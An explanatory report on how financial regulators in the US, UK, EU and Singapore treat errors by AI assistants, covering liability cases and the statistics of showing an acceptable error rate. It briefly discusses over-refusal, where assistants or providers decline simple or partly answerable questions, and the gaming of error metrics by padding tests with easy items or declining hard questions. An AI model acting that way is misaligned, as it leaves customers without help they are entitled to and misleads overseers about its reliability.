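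FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, describes what it expects firms to consider when they use generative AI, but creates no new rules. According to Debevoise, FINRA encourages firms to test their systems for accuracy and reliability, keep logs of prompts and answers, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors. The logs would help a firm find every customer who received a wrong figure. Recording the version matters because a test of one model is weak evidence of how its replacement will perform.

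Much of the use FINRA had seen by then was internal. The most common application was summarising documents and extracting information from them, according to its announcement of the report. These tasks can produce the same misread figures as a customer chatbot, but an employee has a chance to catch the error before a customer sees it.

Firms also have to be careful about how they describe an assistant's accuracy. Debevoise notes that US authorities have charged financial firms with misstating their use of AI, which is known as AI washing. A hallucination rate based on a narrow definition could similarly mislead customers, because many would assume that all the other answers were right.

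FINRA published its next report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA is particularly concerned about agents, which can make a hallucinated error worse by acting on it. For example, an agent that misreads a cash balance of $2,100 as $21,000 might place an order the customer cannot pay for. FINRA suggests keeping agents out of trading and payment systems, logging their activity in detail and deciding in advance who can shut them down.

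### US banks

From 2011 to 2026, US bank supervisors used guidance known as SR 11-7 to explain how banks should test and control their models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with new guidance. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

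The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and also excluded simple arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules. An assistant that uses a language model to choose a database query and a short program to calculate revenue growth could therefore fall entirely outside the guidance, while the bank's statistical model for predicting loan defaults falls within it.

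The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and the agencies do not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But supervisors can still act if poor control of a model leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*. The agencies also expect banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for tools the guidance excludes, according to a footnote reproduced in *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Roval AI. A bank therefore can't treat the exclusion of chatbots as permission to leave them untested.

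In April, the agencies said they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future", but they do not appear to have published that request by early December 2026. By June, supervisors had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions that examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk categories they may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), so these questions could reach many small banks.

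Then, on 4 November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. It concerns ordinary AI systems already in use at banks. The OCC adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI after a recent executive order. The framework covers customer service, lending, payments and other activities, and the OCC expects to update it regularly. It does not create requirements for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

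The OCC (2026) tells examiners that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase, and that technical sophistication matters less. In its example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees write drafts. By the same reasoning, a customer assistant that gives a branch's opening hours needs few controls, but one that tells a customer whether a payment will overdraw an account needs more, even if both use the same model. If the assistant can also make the payment, the bank has reason to add further checks.

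Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, similarly argued in July that regulators should treat low-risk uses of AI more lightly, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. Deciding what counts as low risk is difficult because a customer can ask the same assistant about opening hours and then about a loan.

The OCC's framework mentions thresholds but lets banks set their own. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adjust its measurements and thresholds to the possible consequences of an error, and its monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions, 20 of them about foreign-currency accounts, and gets four of those 20 and six of the other 980 wrong. Its overall error rate is 1%, but its error rate on questions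 about foreign-currency accounts is 20%.

The amount of human involvement can also vary under the framework. A person may approve an answer before anyone uses it (human-in-the-loop), or monitor the system and be able to intervene (human-on-the-loop). Approving every reply would remove much of the benefit of an instant assistant. Monitoring keeps the assistant fast, but a customer may spend money based on a wrong balance before an employee notices the error. A bank could combine the two by sending only questions with serious consequences to an employee.

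### The United Kingdom

Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Among other things, a firm must avoid causing foreseeable harm and communicate in a way that helps customers make informed decisions. The FCA judges firms by what it could reasonably expect of a prudent firm, so a single wrong answer from an assistant is not automatically a breach.

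What a firm knows about its assistant therefore matters. If its tests show that the assistant often gives last year's interest rate when a table has two columns of rates, harm to customers is foreseeable, and the firm would find it hard to justify leaving the assistant unchanged. Choosing not to test would also be hard to justify, because a prudent firm would probably have looked for such a common type of error.

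The FCA also relies on the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm's business. An executive responsible for customer service cannot simply pass that accountability to a software supplier. The FCA (2026) announced that it would avoid additional AI regulations and rely on its existing frameworks.

The same announcement describes AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI systems with support from the FCA and Advai, a company that tests AI. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. A second group of eight firms, including Barclays, UBS and the credit information company Experian, began testing in April 2026. Their projects include explaining credit scores to consumers, making payments through AI agents and providing targeted investment support, meaning suggestions designed for groups of customers with similar needs.

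The tests end in December, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first three months of 2027. The evaluation could provide evidence about errors in real use, which benchmarks based on company filings cannot. But the firms applied to take part and receive expert help, so their results may be better than a typical firm's. The FCA also promised to report later in 2026 on good and poor practice in the use of AI. Examples from real firms could show how much testing the regulator considers sufficient for a particular use, even without a required score.

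In July 2026, the FCA published the Mills Review, which its board had commissioned to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The review followed criticism of UK regulators by members of parliament, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). It makes seven recommendations, including that the FCA monitor the move towards autonomous systems and adapt its rules, and that it expand its support for firms testing AI. Research for the FCA suggests that a fifth of people, about 11 million UK adults, are likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they set, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*.

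Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, responded that relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime had been critical to keeping pace with change. The recommendations therefore suggest adapting the current approach rather than replacing it with technical limits on error.

### The same question to a general chatbot

A customer who asks a broker's assistant for the invented company's EBITDA would have different protection from one who asks a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. This would be true even if both gave the same answer, 180 million dollars, and ran on the same model.

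| | Broker's assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible to a financial regulator | The broker | Usually nobody |
| Rules on misleading answers | Financial rules and general law | General law |
| Records of the conversation | The broker must meet financial record-keeping rules | The provider follows its own policy and general law |
| Where a customer can take a dispute | A financial dispute scheme or a court | Usually the provider or a court |

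A customer's protection depends on the firm offering the service. A broker that builds its assistant on a general model remains responsible for the answers, and its customer may be able to use FINRA's dispute resolution service. In the UK, the customer of a regulated firm can usually complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. A company that only provides a general chatbot is normally outside both schemes.

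Regulatory requirements also depend on the type of answer. In the UK, reading EBITDA from a published table is generally information, while recommending that a customer buy the shares can be regulated advice. A conversation can move from information to advice in a single sentence, and the customer may not notice. The provider of a general chatbot may then have to consider whether it needs permission to give such answers, even though it never intended to offer financial advice.

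The Mills Review's first recommendation is to "secure and adapt" the regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that need the FCA's authorisation from those that do not. The FCA is considering whether to bring general chatbots under its oversight as people use them more for financial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*.

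Keeping financial rules for banks' assistants but not for general chatbots could weaken the protection customers already have. A bank worried about liability may instruct its assistant to decline difficult questions. Some customers will then ask a general chatbot, which might answer from memory without access to their accounts. The bank's error rate would fall, but its customers might rely on more wrong figures. Extending the rules to general chatbots also has a drawback, because providers might respond by refusing even simple questions about interest or tax.

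### The European Union and Singapore

The EU's AI Act applies different duties to different uses. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A label reading "You are chatting with an AI assistant" would meet that purpose, but customers could not learn from it how often the assistant is wrong.

The Act's accuracy requirement, Article 15, applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. A chatbot that extracts an applicant's income from payslips so that a bank can decide whether to lend may well be high-risk, but one that reads out an account balance is not high-risk merely because it deals with money. The earlier loan test for the invented company would not be in this category, because the credit-scoring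 provision covers people rather than companies.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy for the system's purpose and consistent performance throughout its life. The Act gives no percentage that would count as appropriate. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in its instructions. Those instructions go to the organisation using the system, so a loan applicant may never see the accuracy figure.

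The high-risk requirements were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements for uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest, but it did not propose postponing the disclosure duty. Firms' existing duties under EU financial law, such as the duty not to mislead investors, apply regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

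The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all types of financial institution and cover generative AI and AI agents. Each institution would keep a list of its AI systems and assess them by their possible impact, their complexity and how much the institution relies on them. It would then choose controls in proportion to the risk, including testing, human oversight and monitoring. Institutions would have 12 months to adapt once the guidelines became final.

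Singapore's approach resembles the OCC's, but Singapore addresses its guidelines to firms, while the OCC's framework is a resource for examiners. A firm in Singapore would therefore know more clearly what its supervisor expects, but it would still have to decide what error rate its customers can tolerate.

### Who pays for a wrong answer?

The best-known ruling on a customer chatbot concerns Air Canada. Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died, and it told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused the claim, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

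Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, he held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to give accurate information and Moffatt had lost money by relying on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

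The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal did not accept that Moffatt should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. A court might take a similar view of an assistant that tells a retail customer "180 million" and links to a table showing 210 million, though it might expect a professional investor to check more. Links to sources still help catch errors, but a firm should not assume that they transfer the risk to the customer.

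*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a limited guide for finance because other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal. The loss was also easy to calculate, since the tribunal could compare two fares. The loss is similarly clear if a bank's assistant overstates a balance and the customer pays an overdraft fee because of it. A customer who sells shares after reading a wrong EBITDA has a harder case, because they would have to show that they relied on the figure and what they would have done with the correct one. The bank could argue that they had other reasons to sell.

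A later case about a general chatbot, *Walters v. OpenAI*, had a different result. A radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzling money. In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI, giving weight to the company's warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes and to the fact that the journalist had not believed the claim. The case concerned harm to reputation, so it does not settle what happens when a bank's customer loses money by relying on a wrong figure. A general warning is also likely to carry less weight when a firm provides an assistant specifically to answer questions about its own accounts.

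The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim under it for injuries, damaged property or destroyed data, but not for a purely financial loss. A customer who loses money because an assistant misread a table would usually need to rely on a contract, financial rules or another part of national law.

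A firm that compensates a customer may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the model or the parser. Whether it succeeds depends largely on their contract, which may limit what the supplier has to pay. Insurance may not cover the rest, because standard policies leave significant gaps in cover for generative AI, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The article also cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. This percentage makes the growth look larger than it is, because there were probably very few such lawsuits in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

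### Should regulators set a number?

Supporters of flexible standards argue that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) says US regulators have signalled that this makes definitive guidance on generative AI impractical, but argues that banks must still confront the risks. The speed of change is a stronger objection to rules about particular methods than to a limit on errors. A rule requiring a certain type of detector could soon be out of date, but a wrong balance harms a customer in the same way whatever technology produced it.

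A better argument for flexibility is that no single limit could suit every use. An error rate of 1% might be acceptable for background research that an analyst will check, but not for an assistant that tells thousands of customers whether they can afford a payment. Regulators who set one limit for both would either risk blocking harmless applications or allow too many wrong answers about payments.

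Firms could also meet a numerical limit without making their assistants safer. Suppose an assistant gets 50 of 1,000 questions about account statements wrong. If the firm adds 4,000 easy questions about opening hours and products to the test, and the assistant answers them all correctly, its error rate falls from 5% to 1%.

| Questions in the test | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 about statements | 50 | 5% |
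| 1,000 about statements and 4,000 easy ones | 50 | 1% |

Customers with questions about their statements would still get a wrong answer 5% of the time. A firm could also lower its measured hallucination rate by having the assistant decline hard questions or by defining hallucination narrowly. A useful limit would have to specify the questions, the grading rules and the share of questions the assistant must answer, as well as the percentage.

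The argument against leaving everything to firms is that words like "reasonable" and "appropriate" give them little help before something goes wrong. A cautious bank may abandon a useful assistant because it cannot tell whether 98% accuracy is enough, while a less careful competitor may launch one after a few demonstrations. American Banker similarly criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Small banks may find this especially hard because they have fewer specialists to design tests.

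Customers cannot compare assistants if flexible rules let every firm choose its own measure and keep the result private. Such rules also rely heavily on enforcement after errors occur, but customers do not complain about errors they never discover, so a supervisor who sees only complaints will underestimate the problem.

Bank agencies had excluded AI agents from their guidance, but in September 2026 a group of US state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach and strengthen the rules, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Congress could do so without setting an accuracy limit, for example by requiring firms to report serious errors, compensate customers or keep a person involved in certain decisions.

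Regulators could also standardise how firms measure errors without setting a single maximum error rate. In many countries, lenders must already calculate and display an annual percentage rate in a prescribed way, even where the law does not cap it, so that borrowers can compare loans with different fees. A similar rule for assistants could require separate error rates for balances, fees and company accounts, and the share of questions that the assistant declined. Supervisors could then demand stricter controls for payments than for background research, and correct answers about opening hours would no longer lower the error rate that a firm reports for statements.

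## What error rate would be acceptable, and how could it be shown?

Suppose a bank tests its assistant on questions about company accounts and finds a wrong figure in 1% of the answers. The bank still has to decide whether 1% is low enough, because regulators leave that decision to firms. Researchers and companies have suggested four kinds of standard: match human accuracy, keep errors too small to matter, answer only when an error is very unlikely, or set a different limit for each use.

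Banks rarely publish their own limits on error rates. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), two employees of the Canadian bank CIBC, argue that firms cannot eliminate hallucinations and should manage the risk instead. They do not say what rate would be acceptable.

Some firms have reported the hallucination rates they see in use, which show what they have tolerated rather than what they should tolerate. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes Ryt AI, a retail banking assistant with more than 50,000 users, and reports hallucinations in fewer than 1.5% of cases. Cho and colleagues report that assessors at another financial service flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as faulty for any reason, then examined 434 of those closely and confirmed 224 hallucinations. If the other flagged answers were similar, about 21.9% of all answers contained a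 hallucination. The two teams may have counted different things, so the gap is weak evidence about which system is safer.

### Matching human accuracy

The best argument for judging an assistant against the human error rate is that a person would otherwise do the work. If an analyst gets three figures in 100 wrong, a firm that rejects an assistant with two errors in 100 will end up with more wrong figures. Spörer compares models with the people who answered his questions about annual reports, though he does not propose the human score as a pass mark.

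The main objection to a human baseline is that human accuracy may be too low. Spörer's annotators were right 82.8% of the time, so an assistant that matched them would get about one question in six wrong. No lender would accept that for a covenant test. Lenders don't accept it from people either, and have a colleague review the work. A fairer baseline is the error rate of the firm's whole process, including review. If an analyst gets 3% of figures wrong and a reviewer catches 77% of those errors, about 0.7% of the figures remain wrong. An assistant whose answers nobody checks would have to match that 0.7% rather than the analyst's 3%.

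Human accuracy is also hard to measure. In *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real financial requests, pairs of senior financial experts judged whether evidence confirmed or refuted a claim, and they agreed on 90.3% of the claims. When experts disagree this often, an analyst's measured accuracy depends partly on who grades it.

### Keeping errors below materiality

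In accounting, a misstatement is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor. Judging an assistant by this standard would mean ignoring harmless slips, such as reporting revenue of $1,249 million instead of $1,250 million, and focusing on errors that could change a decision. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM test financial assistants this way, allowing numbers to differ by up to 5%, which they say reflects materiality under US accounting rules.

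In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the main source on this 5% figure, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission explain how they interpret materiality and warn against using the figure that way. In their example, a company's errors overstate net income by 4%, and the managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%. The staff disagree. They accept 5% as a first step in the analysis, but say that relying only on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

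The bulletin lists circumstances in which a smaller error may be material, such as when it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit, affects an important segment or determines whether a company complies with a loan covenant. If an assistant understates the 2025 revenue of the invented company from the earlier sections by 5%, at 1,187.5 million dollars, growth since 2024 appears to be 8.0% instead of 13.6%. If it reports the company's 12 million dollar loss on disposals as a gain, it turns a loss into a profit with an error of only 24 million dollars, or 1.9% of revenue.

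Companies sometimes tell the SEC that even an error of more than 5% of earnings is immaterial because earnings were unusually low that year. *FinVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors planted in financial statements, accordingly uses the range from 0.5% to 5% to measure how sensitive a model is, not to separate harmless errors from harmful ones.

Automatic checks can be tuned to catch more of these small errors, but doing so can also cause more false alarms. *FinGround* reports that numerical tolerances caught 89% of wrong values within 5% of the truth but raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

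Materiality, a rule for financial statements, applies only partly to single answers. It can help a bank decide which wrong answers to count, but not how many to accept, because it concerns the size and context of a misstatement rather than how often misstatements occur. Accountants also judge a misstatement against the statements as a whole, while a customer who asks one question may see only one number, without that context.

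Judging materiality requires knowing the circumstances, and an assistant usually doesn't know whether a customer is curious about a company or planning to lend it money. The SEC staff also distinguish estimates from items that a company can measure precisely. A 5% allowance may suit a forecast but not a figure copied from a table, which has only one right value.

### Answering only when an error is very unlikely

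An assistant could aim for almost no errors among the answers it gives and decline the other questions. The best argument for this standard is that a user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but may not notice a wrong figure.

*FormaFin* (2026) tests a system on a narrow task, answering questions about financial clauses, including how much room a company has left under a limit. A small model turns each clause into a formula, and the system accepts another model's answer only if it agrees with the formula's result. Between 99.0% and 99.9% of the accepted answers were correct. Mistral-7B answered only 24.1% of all the questions correctly, but 99.0% of its accepted answers were correct.

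The main objection is that the system would refuse to answer too many questions. The check wrongly flagged about 5% of correct answers. With Mistral-7B, the system would accept roughly 23 answers in 100 and leave the other 77 to someone else. A better model would leave far fewer, but its remaining errors may be harder to catch. The check caught 98.0% to 99.7% of the errors made by open models and 95.6% of those made by a leading commercial one.

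Refusing to answer also prevents few errors when the system uses a poor measure of which answers are likely to be wrong. *VerifiQuant* (2026) describes a system that asked a model each of 250 questions five times and used the agreement among the answers to decide whether to respond. The strictest setting reduced the number of answers from 222 to 210 and the number of wrong ones from 20 to 16. The error rate fell only from 9.0% to 7.6%, because the model usually gave the same answer all five times, whether it was right or wrong.

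A system can also refuse too broadly. JurisTech, which advises banks and lenders on AI, gave eight models 15 ordinary questions to get them used to answering, then 30 science and finance questions with no correct answer among the options. One finance question asked for the return on equity of a food stall without giving the owner's share of the business. According to JurisTech's *2026 LLM Hallucination Benchmark Research Note* (2026), the weakest model invented the missing values. Grok 4.20 avoided inventing data but dismissed all the flawed questions together, including some it could have partly answered.

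GPT-5.4 improved from "fair" to "very good" when the prompt told it to answer truthfully and honestly, but GLM 5.1 got worse. These ratings are only a rough guide because the models graded one another. JurisTech recommends that banks test refusals on their own documents and prompts, but it doesn't give a maximum error rate.

### A different limit for each use

It makes sense to allow more errors in background notes than in loan decisions, because errors there do less harm. Zhang and colleagues take this view in FAITH. They consider the 4% to 8% error rates of the best models in their test significant where precision is essential, but say that leading models are approaching the accuracy needed for less critical work. They do not give an acceptable error rate for either kind of use.

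*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) gives numerical limits on hallucination for models that summarize financial documents. The limits depend on the type of hallucination, not on how the model is used.

| Type of hallucination | Example | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Invented amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | Below 5% |
| Other invented number | "growth of 11%" | Below 10% |
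| Unsupported claim without a number | "maintained stable debt levels" | Below 15% |

The limits get looser as the errors get harder to detect. This may reflect what a firm can realistically measure, but it matches the harm poorly, because readers are least likely to notice the errors with the loosest limit. The recommendations also rest on a test of versions of only one small model, Mistral-7B. The original version had a measured rate of 5.4% for invented amounts. Li and Liu call this near zero, although it exceeds their own limit. Part of the 5.4% came from genuine figures that their detector flagged by mistake.

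Khatchadourian and Franco decide which tasks a model may be used for based on how consistent its outputs are. They approve two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for all regulated tasks because these gave identical outputs every time, and they restrict the use of larger models that did not. Consistency helps an auditor who needs to reproduce an answer, but a consistent model can still misread the same figure every time.

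The main objection to error limits that vary with use is that the firm chooses which category its assistant belongs to. It could call the assistant a general information tool and apply a loose limit, even though it knows customers use the answers to make payments. The categories are easier to defend if the firm has to state what an error would cost and calculate the limit from that.

### When does it pay to rely on an unchecked answer?

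Let *e* be the error rate, *C* the cost of a check that finds and corrects every error, *V* the value of a right answer and *L* the loss from a wrong one. Someone who relies on unchecked answers gains *V* when the answer is right and loses *L* when it is wrong, so the average gain is

(1 − *e*)*V* − *eL*.

Someone who checks every answer always ends up with the right figure and gains *V* − *C*. Relying on unchecked answers is better when

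(1 − *e*)*V* − *eL* > *V* − *C*,

which simplifies to

*e* < *C*/(*V* + *L*).

The value of a right answer belongs in the formula because a user who gets a wrong answer suffers the loss and also misses the benefit of the right figure.

If a check costs 10 dollars, or about six minutes of an analyst's time at 100 dollars an hour, and *V* + *L* is 5,000 dollars, the limit on the error rate is 10/5,000, or 0.2%. At an error rate of 1%, leaving an answer unchecked costs 50 dollars on average, so the check is worth paying for. At 0.1%, the average is 5 dollars, which is less than the price of the check.

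The limit changes enormously with the stakes. The amounts in this table are illustrations.

| Use | Cost of a check | *V* + *L* | Highest error rate to leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual lookup before a meeting | $10 | $100 | 10% |
| Figure in an analyst's work | $10 | $5,000 | 0.2% |
| Loan decision | $10 | $500,000 | 0.002% |

The limit for the loan is one error in 50,000 answers. No current system comes close to that on realistic questions, so the lender should pay the 10 dollars to check the answer. For the casual lookup, many current systems are good enough. The formula applies only if a right answer is worth more than the check costs. If a right answer is worth only 5 dollars, nobody should pay 10 to check it, and the choice is between relying on the unchecked answer and not asking.

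People miss errors, so a real check is worth less than the formula assumes. If the reviewer finds only 77% of them, the limit in the 5,000-dollar example rises from 0.2% to 0.26%. The limit rises only because a weaker check is slightly less worth paying for, and some errors remain even after the firm has paid.

A firm can often save money by applying the formula to groups of answers instead of to the overall average. Suppose a detector sorts 1,000 answers into 900 with an error rate of 0.1% and 100 with an error rate of 5%. The average error rate is 0.59%, which is above the 0.2% limit, so the firm might decide to check every answer for 10,000 dollars. Checking only the risky 100 costs 1,000 dollars and leaves an average of 0.9 errors among the other 900. At 5,000 dollars per error, those add 4,500 dollars, for a total of 5,500 dollars.

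The acceptable error rate also depends on whose losses are counted. The bank pays to check answers, but the customer may bear most of the loss from a wrong one. If an error costs a customer thousands of dollars and the bank only a 50-dollar credit, a bank that counts only its own losses will accept far too many errors. A limit meant to protect customers has to include their losses.

### How many test questions would prove it?

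Suppose a firm wants to show that its assistant's error rate is below 0.2%. If the true rate is *e* and errors are independent, the probability of answering *n* questions in a row correctly is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. An assistant with an error rate of 0.2% would therefore have about a 5% chance of answering 1,500 questions without an error (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and one with a higher rate would have a smaller chance. If the firm's assistant answers all 1,500 correctly, the firm can claim a rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence.

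The firm can quickly estimate how many test questions it needs by dividing 3 by the highest acceptable error rate. If the assistant makes even one error, the firm needs a bigger test to support the same claim.

| Claimed error rate | Questions needed with no errors | Questions needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | About 60 | About 95 |
| Below 1% | About 300 | About 475 |
| Below 0.2% | About 1,500 | About 2,400 |
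| Below 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,500 |

Even a good assistant may fail such a test. One with a true error rate of 0.1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of answering all 1,500 questions correctly. Unless the firm uses a much larger test, an assistant needs an error rate far below the limit to pass most of the time.

Even perfect results on a small test prove little. Khatchadourian and Franco ran each experimental condition 16 times. If a model gives the same output in all 16 runs, its measured consistency is 100%, but that result only rules out an inconsistency rate above about 17%, at 95% confidence.

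The usual textbook margin of error is misleading here because it depends on how much the scores vary. After 1,500 right answers, the scores do not vary, so the margin is zero, as if the assistant could never make a mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this calculation, which relies on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Comparing two very accurate assistants takes even more questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates how large a test must be to detect a given difference. By the standard formula it uses, a firm would need about 11,700 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4%. Testing many products also makes it more likely that one will look better than it is by chance. If a firm tests ten assistants that all have an error rate of exactly 0.2%, there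 is a 40% chance that at least one will answer 1,500 questions without an error. The library corrects for this when it compares many models.

The answer key also has to be nearly perfect. At the fault rate Spörer found in his own key, a key for 1,500 questions would contain about 41 faulty answers.

### Why a clean test can prove less than it seems

The calculation assumes that every question is an independent trial, but wrong answers about the same document often occur together. If a parser attaches the wrong year to a column, every answer from that column may be wrong. Spörer asks six questions about each annual report, so 1,500 of his questions would cover only 250 reports. If the answers about each report were either all right or all wrong, a test with no errors would amount to 250 trials and would show only that the error rate is below 1.2%. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between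 answers about the same report, it would amount to about 750 trials and would show that the error rate is below 0.4%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends adjusting the margin of error for how strongly the results within each group are related. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows that this adjustment can also fail in small tests. The simplest remedy is to use more documents and ask fewer questions about each. Repeating questions does not help much, so asking 150 questions ten times each is no substitute for asking 1,500 different ones. *evalci* warns that treating repeated answers as independent makes a result look more certain than it is.

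A clean result also applies only to questions like those in the test. Zhou and colleagues took their 230 questions from real requests but removed duplicates and questions that depended on earlier conversation, so they say the set is not a random sample of what users ask. The choice of questions matters because the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 12.2% for the simplest requests to 19.6% for the most complex. A bank should draw its test questions at random from those its customers ask. To make separate claims about balances, fees and company accounts, it needs about 1,500 questions for each.

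A test result can become obsolete when the model or the software running it changes, and a firm that uses a model through a provider's service may not control when that happens. Khatchadourian and Franco cite Anthropic's September 2025 report that a fault in the software that selects tokens had caused random anomalies in Claude's output. They also cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a large model 1,000 times, with random selection switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because of the way servers process several requests together, which can slightly change the calculations.

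Test results also depend on the firm's own software. Zhou and colleagues ran the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in four agent programs, and its average quality score ranged from 71 to 89 out of 100. A firm therefore needs to test the complete system, including its search tools and instructions, and test it again after changing any part.

Between full tests, the firm can check a random sample of answers. If it checks 300 answers a week and finds no errors, it can rule out an error rate above 1% for that week. It would notice a large rise in errors quickly, but it could miss a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% for months.

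### Reports with many figures

The chance of an error grows with the number of figures in a report, as it does with the number of steps in a question. Suppose a report contains 20 figures, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the report has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

| Reliability of each figure | 5 figures | 20 figures | 100 figures |
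|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.8% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

If errors tend to occur together, fewer reports will contain any, but those that do will contain more. In the extreme case, every figure would be wrong in 1% of the reports and right in the rest.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often hallucinations occurred in single claims and in whole answers across 18 combinations of models and agent programs. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the agent had no evidence for it and outside evidence refuted it. Depending on the combination, between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. For example, one of Kimi K3's answers included the claim that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had risen by 16.6% since the start of the year, although the data the model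 had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

The true share of answers with a factual error could be higher, because this count leaves out mistakes that an agent copied from a faulty source. But one wrong figure does not make a report useless. The SEC staff tell companies to consider each misstatement separately and then all of them together. A reader could judge a report the same way, ignoring a slip in a minor item but rejecting the report if revenue is wrong.

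A firm that wants 99% of its 20-figure reports to be error-free needs an error rate of about 0.05% per figure. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, its assistant would have to answer about 6,000 independent test questions without a mistake.
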